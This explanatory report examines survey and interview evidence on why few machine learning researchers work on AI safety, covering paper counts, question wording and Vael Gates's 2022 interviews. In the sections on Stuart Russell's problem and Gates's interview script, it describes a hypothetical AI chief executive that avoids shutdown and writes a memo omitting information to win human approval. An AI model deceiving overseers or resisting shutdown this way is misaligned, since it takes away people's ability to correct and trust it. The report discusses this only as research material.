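# Interview and Survey Evidence on Why Machine Learning Researchers Do or Do Not Work on AI Safety

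## What is the question, and what evidence bears on it?

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks that artificial intelligence systems pose, rather than to make them more capable. A minority of machine learning researchers work on it. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and most current AI comes from it. Several groups have surveyed researchers in the field about AI safety since 2016, and in 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, asking many whether they would work on it themselves.

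Most machine learning researchers who reply to surveys say that safety deserves more priority than it gets. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed authors at two leading conferences in 2019, and 68% wanted safety to have higher priority. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found broad agreement on this in a much larger 2023 survey. Yet only a small share of the field's published research is about safety. Why do so few of the people who endorse this research go on to do it, and how much can interviews and surveys establish about their reasons?

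### How much AI research is about safety

The most recent count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at the three main machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.0% in 2022 and 8.3% (999 of 11,979) in 2026. The 2026 figure includes only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet met.

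A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes. "AI safety" here means work on the most advanced systems and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. The other three classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covers everything else. Within safety, the largest topic over the eight years is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) has 298, and control (ways to contain a system that may be working against its operators) has 9.

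The count excludes workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety work appears. This matters less here because the surveys and interviews also drew their participants from the big conferences. A bigger limitation is that nobody scored the papers for relevance to severe risks, so the 8.3% may include narrow work only loosely related to them.

A much broader definition gives a lower figure. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles in English between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all English-language AI research. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real conditions, which includes robustness, explainability, bias and testing as well as alignment. The share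 is small despite this broad definition because the total is huge and includes every applied paper, such as those on medical uses.

A rough update from newer ETO data puts AI safety at about 3% of AI research articles. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024 and gives them as 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all. The 3% is calculated from these rounded figures, and ETO does not publish it.

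The conference count is the better measure to compare with the surveys, and it has risen. Nine accepted papers were about safety in 2019, the year of Zhang and colleagues' survey, and about one in a hundred were when Gates held the interviews. People who asked for more safety research in those years have since got much more of it, mostly from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had a link to one of these bodies, against 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could check. (They matched papers against a fixed list and estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, so the true number is somewhat higher.) Either ordinary machine learning researchers have been moving into safety, or their existing interests have drifted towards topics that the classifier labels as safety, and the count does not show which.

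### What researchers mean by "safety"

The surveys defined the term differently from the counts and from each other. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, described safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond what capability research already achieves. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used a wider description that included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. They caution that this change may explain part of the rise in support, from 47% in the first survey to 68% in the second.

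Definitions of safety work vary widely, as two figures from 2019 show. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 15% of respondents chose the top point on a familiarity scale, "very familiar (worked on the topic)". In the conference count, 0.3% of that year's accepted papers were on safety. Both figures can be right, since the survey covers a whole career and a broad definition, while the count covers a single year and a narrower one. But the fifty-fold gap means that many people who say "I already work on safety" have something else in mind than the person who asks.

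Definitions of AI safety research differ. A researcher who trains a driverless car's camera system to recognise pedestrians in fog works on safety in the everyday sense of preventing accidents. ETO would probably count a paper on this work, because its list includes robustness to conditions that a system did not meet in training. The 2016 AI Impacts definition would probably exclude it, because improving recognition is what capability research aims to do.

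*AI alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. An engineer who tunes a chatbot to follow instructions may well describe the job as alignment. Gates had a different case in mind, an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, whose designers cannot translate that wish into a formula the system will follow. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 41% of the people Gates spoke to had heard of AI alignment, compared with 76% who had heard of AI safety in some capacity.

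*Near-term safety* covers the robustness, privacy, fairness or interpretability of present systems. Someone who stops outsiders from recovering patients' records from a trained model can fairly claim to work on it. Gates's project classed privacy as near-term safety, but ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, so the same person would probably count as a safety researcher only in Gates's dataset.

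*Long-term safety* means work on the risks of advanced AI, that is, very general systems able to do most human jobs. It includes alignment of such systems, but interpretability is a borderline case. One researcher inspects a network to show a doctor why it flagged a scan, while another uses similar tools in the hope of catching a future system that deceives its operators. Both might answer yes if asked whether they work on safety. In the interviews, Gates meant to ask about safety for advanced systems, but some people said they worked on safety and then described near-term research. The project gave that reply its own label.

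### Who the researchers are, and how the studies reached them

The "machine learning researchers" in these studies are mostly people with a recent paper at NeurIPS, ICML or a similar venue. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 such authors, and 17% completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a person has published and how often others cite it. Of Gates's 97 interviewees, 38 were PhD students, 66 worked only in academia and 21 only in industry. Researchers who build products and seldom publish are largely missing from these studies, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for their own sample.

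A survey asks many people the same questions, so its percentages can be compared between groups and, if the wording stays the same, between years. Surveys provide little information about people's reasons, and respondents cannot ask what a term covers. Small changes in wording can also change answers a lot. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although the two events look nearly identical.

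In semi-structured interviews, the interviewer works from a core list of questions but can follow up, skip or rephrase. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates describes 40- to 60-minute Zoom conversations with researchers who were recruited by cold email and paid for their time. This format brings out reasons and exposes misunderstandings like the one about near-term work, but the interviewer also influences the answers. Gates explains in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that the interviewer and researcher began by discussing arguments for concern about advanced AI. The researchers were therefore reacting to arguments they had just heard, and might have answered differently if they had filled in a form alone.

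Tag counts from the interviews mean something different from survey percentages. A tag is a label that a reader attaches to a passage of a transcript so that similar answers can be counted. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said that misuse of AI worried them more than misaligned AI, but the other 80 did not necessarily disagree, because interviewees were not each asked whether they agreed. One person's answers can also get several tags on the same topic, which is why the percentages for when interviewees expect advanced AI to arrive add up to more than 100%.

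The table lists the main studies. AI Impacts began its survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, and Grace and colleagues report the 2023 round.

| Study | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Question that bears on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first round | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | How much priority safety research should have, compared with now |
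| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018, and some participants from the 2016 round | 524 | "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?"; also, how familiar they were with safety research |
| Gates, *Interviews* | February–March 2022 | 92 people picked at random from NeurIPS and ICML 2021 submissions, and 5 whom others recommended | 97, of whom 55 gave an answer on their own work | Whether they would work on AI alignment, in varying words |
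| AI Impacts, second round | 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | about 700 | As in 2016 |
| AI Impacts, third round (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | As in 2016 |

The respondent totals overstate the evidence on any one point. To keep its 2023 questionnaire short, AI Impacts asked only a random part of the sample most of the questions. For instance, 1,714 people gave the forecast about tasks, and 774 gave the one about occupations.

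### Belief, priority and choice

The questions in the table concern three different things, and much confusion about the gap comes from treating them as one. Researchers can report a belief about the risk, such as how likely advanced AI is to do great harm. They can report a view on priority, meaning what society or the field should put more effort into. They can also report their own choice of work, either what they work on now or what they guess they would work on if circumstances changed.

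A researcher can want more safety research without fearing a catastrophe from AI, or take the risk seriously without wanting more research. Respondents to the 2019 survey read a description of safety research that was about robust and trustworthy systems, so they could want more of it without believing in any catastrophe. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that researchers fear advanced AI. Grace and colleagues asked about that fear directly, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of their respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Some of Gates's interviewees expected the field to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, so they could take the problem seriously and still see no need for a special effort.

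Researchers can think AI safety should get more priority without being committed to working on it. A botanist can consistently want more malaria research without switching to it, if others are better placed to do the work. The survey question about priority is also relative to current levels and sets no target. When safety made up 0.3% of conference papers, someone who would have been content with 1% and someone who wanted a third of the field to switch could both ask for "more". So a large majority can favor more safety research while few papers are about safety, and the surveys alone cannot show that researchers are failing to act on their convictions.

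The harder case is a researcher who thinks the risk is serious and that they could help reduce it, but who works on something else. Finding such people requires asking the same person about both their beliefs and their choice of work. Among the questions in the table, only Gates's is about what respondents might work on in future. Gates tended to skip it with people who thought advanced AI would never arrive or who rejected the arguments for concern, so the 55 who answered lean towards those who had already granted that there might be a problem.

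## Do AI researchers want more safety research?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think society should give safety research more priority. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that 69% held this view, up from 49% in 2016, and the share was close to 70% in the two later rounds. Support is weaker for work on a specific safety problem. Only 27% of respondents in 2022 thought that work on the alignment problem was more valuable at the time than work on other problems in AI. The apparent gap between researchers' opinions and their practice depends a good deal on which of these figures is used.

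### The wording of the question

Respondents first read the AI Impacts definition of safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. The work had to reduce risk "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". This excludes, for instance, the reduction in wrong diagnoses that comes from making a medical system more capable.

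Four examples followed:

- making machine learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness and not of capability
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its future
- formal verification for AI, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to get the greatest public benefit from AI

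AI Impacts then asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Respondents chose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more".

This is an easy question to say yes to. It is about society, so a respondent who answers "much more" may be thinking of government grants, a philosophy department or a regulator's research staff. Lawyers and economists could do the policy research in the fourth example, and people with no worries about AI could support it because it aims to maximise benefits. Respondents also did not have to say which other research should shrink to make room, and many might have given the same answer about AI for medicine or climate science.

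### Who received it

For the 2022 round, AI Impacts randomly divided everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between its own survey and one run by other researchers. It contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The response rate was 17%, the same as Zhang and colleagues got in 2019.

The 2023 round was much larger because AI Impacts added ICLR, two general AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at any of the six venues in 2022 and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of those, 2,778 (15%) responded. The team had first tested the invitation on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended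 the offer to everyone. The emails described the survey only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views on its subject.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) responded. AI Impacts then removed the people it had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who responded, and reports a final number of 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at those venues.

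Moving from two venues to six could have changed the results even if nobody's opinion had changed. For some questions, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so comparing 2022 with 2023 is reasonable. In 2023, 1,329 people answered the question about priority.

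### The answers from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts gives the full spread of answers for the first two rounds.

| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The share of respondents who chose one of the top two answers was 49% in 2016 and 69% in 2022 (the rounded 2022 figures add up to 68%). Grace and colleagues report 70% for 2023, and Portfolio reports 72% for 2024.

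The twenty-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is far too large to be chance, and a gap that size would stand out even if only a hundred people had answered in each round. Nearly all of the rise was in the share answering "much more", which more than doubled, while "about the same" fell by almost half and "more" did not change. This is what one would expect if many researchers had moved up one step, some from "about the same" to "more" and a similar number from "more" to "much more". The share who wanted less or much less safety research fell only slightly, from 13% to 11%.

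The share of researchers who want more safety research has barely changed since 2022. It was 69% that year, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The 2023 result, based on 1,329 answers, has a margin of error of two or three points, and the 2024 margin is at least two points, so all three figures could reflect the same underlying opinion. This stability is surprising because the 2022 survey closed some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2023, researchers had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and their forecast for when machines will do every task better than people had moved more than a decade earlier. Support for more safety research still rose by only one point, so most of it formed before the public took an interest.

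The answers are relative to the current level of safety research, though, which has grown. A researcher who answered "more" in both 2022 and 2024 may therefore have wanted a good deal more in absolute terms the second time. Respondents may instead have had a fixed impression of safety as neglected and not noticed its growth. The percentages would be the same in either case.

For the 2016 survey, AI Impacts gives 49%, the sum of the 35% and 14% in its breakdown, while Zhang and colleagues give 47%. AI Impacts does not explain the difference, which could easily come from different decisions about which incomplete questionnaires to include. The rise to 2022 is at least twenty points with either figure.

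### The 2019 survey and its broader definition

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 figure of 68% is almost identical to the 2022 AI Impacts figure. If the two surveys measured the same thing, nearly all of the rise happened in the three years after 2016, and opinion has been flat since. But Zhang and colleagues described safety research more broadly, which may have raised their figure, and support under AI Impacts' narrower definition may have kept rising until 2022. AI Impacts cautions that Zhang and colleagues changed many of the 2016 questions, so much of their data is not directly comparable with the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

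Surveying the same people again could help settle the matter by separating changes in researchers' views from changes in who publishes at these conferences. The second effect could be large, because newcomers might hold different views from the people who published in 2015. AI Impacts set up such a panel in 2022. It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or Zhang and colleagues' survey, asked them the same questions again and added some of Zhang and colleagues' questions. Its 2022 results page describes this design but does not report the panel's answers.

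### Does the definition change the answer?

The one direct experiment on this comes from the 2023 round. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the original definition with its four examples, and others the same text with a fifth example about finding, measuring and reducing biases in AI models so that their decisions are fair and ethical. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. A Welch t-test comparing their averages gave a p-value of 0.564, meaning that if the extra example had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up in more than half of such experiments. The team therefore combined the two groups to get the 70%.

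Mentioning bias in the list did not noticeably change how much safety research people wanted. A high p-value alone does not prove that two groups are the same, because a small experiment can miss a real difference, but this experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. The measured difference was 0.03 standard deviations, and with 1,329 respondents the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.14, which is roughly a seventh of the distance between "more" and "much more" on the five-point scale.

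The experiment does not settle whether support depends on how AI safety is described. Both groups read the same core definition, and both lists mixed work on present systems with work on advanced AI. The original list already contained interpretability and public policy, so respondents inclined to think of safety in everyday terms could do so without the example about bias. A shorter list would have been more informative, for instance one that gave only the example about existential risk. Support might then have fallen sharply, or it might have stayed the same because people react to the words "AI safety" and pay little attention to what follows. The experiment also does not justify treating the 2019 figure as equivalent to the others, since Zhang and colleagues changed the core description and not just one example.

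### What the majority is asking for

Answers to other questions in the same surveys suggest which risks respondents have in mind. In 2023, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 86% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping to spread false information, and 79% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. In 2024, the figures were 83% and 77%, according to Portfolio, and 46% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

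Many people who want more safety research are therefore probably thinking, at least in part, about what people will do with AI. Research on detecting faked videos, for example, fits the AI Impacts definition because its main aim is to reduce a risk, but it has little to do with alignment. A researcher who wants more of it does not necessarily want to work on alignment. People can worry about both kinds of harm, and 46% is still a lot of people, but the 70% figure does not measure support for alignment research in particular.

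Many researchers who want more safety research do not want AI progress to slow down. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% somewhat or much faster progress. If 70% want more safety research and only 35% prefer a slower pace, then at least half of those who want more safety research prefer the current speed or a faster one. By the end of 2024 the shares preferring slower and faster progress were equal, at 34% each, and the share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Most of these researchers seem to regard safety research as an addition to AI development, which helps explain its popularity. A proposal to replace other work with safety research would probably have received less support.

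### Stuart Russell's problem

The AI Impacts surveys also include questions about a specific problem that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2014. Respondents read his argument before answering. Russell worries about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, rather than about machines becoming conscious. He defines the quality of a decision by how well its expected results score on the system's utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes from worse to better.

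Russell sees two difficulties. A system's objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also prefer to keep itself running and to acquire computing power and other physical resources, because these help with almost any task. Russell gives a mathematical reason why a small mismatch matters. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective does not constrain them.

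Designers might tell a warehouse robot to move as many boxes per hour as possible. If rougher handling saves even a fraction of a second per box, the robot does best on this objective by handling boxes as roughly as it can without losing time. The designers cared about breakages but left them out of the objective. Russell sums up the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and compares it with the story of King Midas.

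AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem and, compared with other problems in AI, how valuable that problem is to work on today and how hard it is. The 2022 answers were as follows.

| Importance | Share | Value of work on it today | Share | Difficulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 4% | Much less valuable | 10% | Much easier | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 14% | Less valuable | 30% | Easier | 9% |
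| Moderately important | 24% | As valuable as other problems | 33% | As hard as other problems | 29% |
| Very important | 37% | More valuable | 19% | Harder | 31% |
| Among the most important in the field | 21% | Much more valuable | 8% | Much harder | 26% |

Fifty-eight percent of respondents called the problem very important or placed it among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. Only 27% thought work on it today was more valuable than work on other problems, and 40% thought it less valuable.

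The 2023 answers were similar. Grace and colleagues report that 54% of respondents thought the problem was at least very important, including 13% who placed it among the most important, and 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems. Respondents again did not generally think that work on alignment was more valuable today than work on other problems. The biggest change was in the top category for importance, which fell from 21% to 13% in a year when AI safety was in the news far more than before. Support for safety research in general stayed the same.

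### Important, but not the thing to work on

In 2022, 58% of respondents thought the problem at least very important, and 27% thought work on it more valuable than other work. Even if all of the 27% were among the 58%, 31% of all respondents thought the problem at least very important but did not rate work on it above other work. Similarly, at least 22% thought it at least moderately important but considered work on it less valuable than work on other problems. The true numbers are probably higher, since these are the lowest that the percentages allow. AI Impacts has released the anonymised 2022 answers, so anyone could count the overlap exactly.

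A researcher can consistently think that alignment is more important than another problem but that working on it now is less valuable. The value of the work depends on how much difference it would make, as well as on what is at stake. For example, a researcher might consider alignment fifty times as important as making medical scanning software work reliably in different hospitals. She estimates that a year of her work would raise the chance of solving the scanning problem by 1 in 100, and the chance of solving alignment by 1 in 10,000. If the scanning problem's importance is set at 1, multiplying importance by the difference she would make gives 0.01 for the scanning work and 0.005 for alignment. By her estimates, the scanning work is twice as valuable, even though alignment is far more important.

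Answers about difficulty can support opposite conclusions here. If a problem is very hard, a year of work on it may achieve little, as in the example. But it may also take decades to solve, which is a reason to start early. Whether to start now depends on whether useful work is possible yet. Two researchers can agree about how hard alignment is and how much it matters but disagree about when to begin, because one thinks it can only be studied properly on systems that do not exist yet and the other thinks the methods can be developed on present systems.

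Respondents may also have thought the problem was far off. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. A year later the date had moved to 2047, but respondents still did not generally rate work on alignment above other work. Perhaps a dozen years made little difference to people who still expected to have two decades left, or perhaps timing was never their main reason. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to explain their ratings.

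The wording of the questions also contributes to the gap between answers about importance and answers about value. Respondents can call any number of problems "very important", but the question about value requires them to choose between problems and doesn't specify what the work should be valuable for. Some may have considered benefit to humanity, others progress in the field, and a few what would be valuable for someone in their own position. Any of these could lead a respondent to answer the two questions differently without doubting the stakes.

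### How much of a gap remains

People who want more safety research but rate other work just as highly can account for much of the gap between the surveys and the published papers. But in 2022, 27% of respondents thought alignment work was more valuable than work on other problems in AI, and another third thought it just as valuable, while only 1.0% of conference papers were about safety. If researchers chose their topics purely by how valuable they thought the work was, alignment papers would have been common by then. Some of the 27% may have meant that alignment work was valuable for others to do, such as people with different training or safer jobs. AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they would do the work themselves, but Gates did.

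## How many of the researchers interviewed in 2022 would work on alignment?

Of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed in February and March 2022, three already worked on alignment and 13 said they might, usually on some condition. The project classified another 35 as a "no". It could not classify the remaining 46, mostly because the interview never reached the question. Those who already worked on alignment or said they might made up 16% of all interviewees, or 31% of those who gave a usable answer. Both figures depend heavily on how Gates ran the interviews and how the project sorted the answers.

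### How Gates found the interviewees

Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, picked 92 people at random from conference submissions, and 86 of them took part in an academic study under ethics review. The other six and the five recommended researchers agreed beforehand that Gates could publish their transcripts without their names. Gates paid these 11 more than the 86. The five were mostly senior people at particular organisations whose opinions about safety seemed especially useful, and Gates doubts that they would have talked without the money.

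Gates later posted a summary of the recruitment email, which described a study of productive AI researchers' views on AI and the future of their field. Its two sample questions asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI and the attitudes recipients would like their colleagues to have. The email did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted mainly people who were already worried about advanced AI.

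Gates recalls a response rate below 5% for the interviews, which would mean writing to more than 1,800 people to get 92 interviews. AI Impacts got a 17% response rate from nearly the same pool a few months later. Gates thinks the people who replied were unusually friendly and sociable, had time to spare, or wanted the money.

Of the 97 researchers interviewed, 87 were men and eight were women. Their median age was about 30, estimated from the year each person finished a first degree. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, nine in Canada and seven in the United Kingdom, though only 27 had taken their first degree in the United States. Sixty-six worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Only three were full professors, while 38 were PhD students. The question "Would you work on this?" means something different to a professor, who can move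 a laboratory to a new topic, than to a student, who may need a supervisor's consent.

### What Gates asked

*Interview with cvgig*, a conversation with an anonymous computational neuroscientist on 24 March 2022, shows the order of questions near the end of the study. Gates first asked what area of AI the neuroscientist worked on, then what the biggest benefits and risks of AI were. The neuroscientist named government surveillance and military targeting as risks. Gates then asked what the world would look like at least 50 years in the future. The neuroscientist expected it to be much the same, and thought that if society did collapse, climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war would be more likely causes than AI.

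Gates then described the progress from AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, a language model that could write text, translate and do some coding and mathematics. Gates said that with continued money, talent and better hardware, AI might reach very general systems, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, or progress might stall without a new approach. Gates asked whether such systems would ever exist and, if so, when. The neuroscientist thought it would take more than 50 years and would not guess further.

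Gates then presented the alignment argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates illustrated it with the AI chief executive with a profit target, and added that turning people's wishes into mathematics might get harder as systems consider a wider range of actions. The neuroscientist agreed completely, and doubted that a society or even a company could settle on an objective.

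The usual script then used the same imaginary AI chief executive to present the instrumental incentives argument, the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. The AI notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the information. Gates stressed that nobody had programmed a survival instinct into the AI, and that it would avoid shutdown only because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Interviewees were split fairly evenly on both arguments.

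Gates asked the neuroscientist for a verdict on the first argument 24 minutes into the interview. At that pace, a 40- to 60-minute interview left 16 to 36 minutes for the second argument and everything after it.

The interview format also changed during the study. At the start of February, in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates announced four sections of questions, beginning with what motivated Duvenaud's work. Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, called himself a hanger-on of the AI safety world. The published transcript contains neither of the two arguments, perhaps because he brought up the risk of runaway AI himself. Gates later dropped the motivation question from the standard list and put more emphasis on whether people would work on alignment. Researchers interviewed in March were therefore more likely to be asked about working on alignment than those interviewed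 in early February.

### From conversations to counts

The project's announcement of its results, *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, credits Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang with tagging the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed with the quantitative analysis. Huang used interview-analysis software and labels that the team created to fit the themes it found. Gates helped and corrected some tags but did not check them all. Neither Huang nor Gates worked blind, so having just read someone dismiss the alignment argument could have influenced how they tagged an ambiguous remark about future work.

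The team then combined tags into broader categories, using rules that affect the totals. For the question about alignment work, someone who said no at one point but expressed interest in long-term safety at another counts as interested. This seems reasonable for a conversation in which people think aloud, but it gives the highest count of interested people consistent with the transcripts.

Readers can check much of this in *Interviews*, which provides 83 of the transcripts. They come from the 11 people who had agreed in advance and the 72 of 86 participants in the academic study who gave permission afterwards.

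### Who had heard of AI safety and AI alignment

Gates asked interviewees whether they had heard of AI safety and what the term meant to them, and then whether they had heard of AI alignment. Gates personally coded each answer as yes or no. About 74 people (76%) had heard of AI safety, and about 40 (41%) had heard of AI alignment.

The five recommended researchers raise the second figure slightly. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that these five had thought about alignment an unusual amount, while most people in the conference sample had not heard of it. If all five had heard of it, then 35 of the other 92 had, or 38%.

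Computer vision researchers were the least likely to have heard of AI safety. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, were more likely than others to have heard of both AI safety and alignment. Senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment. The groups are small and the team ran many comparisons, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

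Having heard of AI safety doesn't imply much knowledge of it. Duvenaud complained that as the term spread, people used it for things like a robot nanny that won't hurt a child, or a factory robot that won't injure workers. The 76% includes anyone who knew the term only in that sense. The interviews took place about eight months before the release of ChatGPT, so both figures would probably be higher today.

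### "Would you work on AI alignment research?"

This was the question Gates wanted answered, but the wording varied from one interview to another. Among the versions were:

- whether the interviewee had done anything at work, or would do anything, about the risks they saw in AI
- how it would have come about if the interviewee were studying these questions a year later
- what would motivate the interviewee to take the subject up
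- a question about what would have to be in place for the interviewee, or just the interviewee's colleagues, to work on long-term AI issues

These questions measure different things. The first is about any risks the interviewee perceives, so a researcher worried about surveillance could truthfully answer yes because of work on privacy. The second and third ask people to imagine that they have taken up the subject and to explain why. Someone with no plans to do so can still answer "I'd need a grant", which a tagger could read as conditional interest. Interviewees can answer the fourth by talking only about other people.

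Fifty-five people had some kind of response, and the team could fit 51 of these into a category.

| Category | People | Share of all 97 | Share of the 51 classed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already working on long-term safety | 3 | 3% | 6% |
| Interested in long-term safety, with a "but" | 13 | 13% | 25% |
| No | 35 | 36% | 69% |
| No usable answer | 46 | 47% | |

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that the three people already doing such work were all academics who expected advanced AI within 50 years and accepted both arguments. Some of them may also have been among the five recommended researchers, so 3% is not a reliable estimate for the field.

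Almost all of the 13 interested people said they would first need something, such as more knowledge of the problem, a specific research question or an incentive. Their interest was also a fairly weak sign of what they would do. Eleven replied to a follow-up some months later, and none reported that the interview had led to anything new in their work.

The 16% share is a better guess than 31% at how many researchers in the sample were open to alignment work, because Gates mostly skipped the question with doubters, few of whom would have said yes. The 31% would be right only if the people without a usable answer were as interested as the rest. It is also imprecise. With only 51 answers, chance error gives a range of about 20% to 45%, which doesn't account for bias in who was asked.

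In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which drew on the same two conferences, 60% of respondents thought work on the alignment problem was at least as valuable as other work in AI. The interviews suggest that far fewer would consider doing it themselves, even after talking for about half an hour about why it might matter. The comparison is rough because the two studies described the problem differently, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

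### Saying yes and counting as a no

Some of the 35 people in the "no" category had said yes, because they took the question to be about safety research in general and were already doing near-term work. The team counted these answers as "no" unless the person also showed interest in long-term safety.

At least five of the category's 35 members are there solely because of their near-term work, since only 30 interviewees gave a plain "no" at any point. These people would count as safety researchers under a broader definition of safety, like the one Zhang and colleagues used in their 2019 survey. The share already working on safety or interested in it would then be at least 21 of 51, or 41%.

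The team's choice was right for the question Gates had in mind, because someone can make image classifiers more robust without agreeing to work on the goals of future AI systems. But calling the category "no" is misleading, because it suggests that 35 people considered alignment research and turned it down.

Other interviewees understood alignment as ethics. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that many people in effect heard the question as whether they had enough freedom to take on a project that was related to their existing research and was about alignment as they understood the word. This would explain why interest in the work had little relation to agreement with the arguments.

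Even a researcher who understood the question could be hard to classify. Duvenaud told Gates that he had spent perhaps 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research. He regretted abandoning some projects halfway and could not point to any concrete contribution to the field. His main research was on something else. A tagger could reasonably label this a yes, because he had done the work, or conditional interest, because he wished he had finished those projects.

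### Did awareness or sector make a difference?

The team compared interest among people who had and had not heard of each term. The published percentages are enough to calculate how many people they represent.

| Group | People classed | Interested or already working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| Had not heard of AI safety | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 25 | 9 | 36% |
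| Had not heard of AI alignment | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| In academia | 40 | 13 | 32% |
| Not in academia | 11 | 3 | 27% |

The gap between 37% and 10% is weak evidence that awareness matters, because the 10% represents one person. If awareness made no difference, a result at least as unusual would still occur about one time in seven.

The gap for alignment is smaller, and it disappears when the three people who already worked on alignment are left out. They had presumably all heard the term. Of the other 22 people who knew it, six (27%) were interested, the same share as among people who had never heard it. Knowing the term therefore seems to have made no difference to whether someone was open to starting. This is less surprising given that Gates had just explained the problem to nearly everyone.

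Lack of awareness is therefore a poor explanation for why so few researchers worked on alignment in 2022. Most of the interviewees had not heard of alignment, but most did not offer to work on it after the interviewer introduced it. However, this was only a 40-minute introduction from a stranger, so the interviews cannot show how many people would have become interested after years of exposure.

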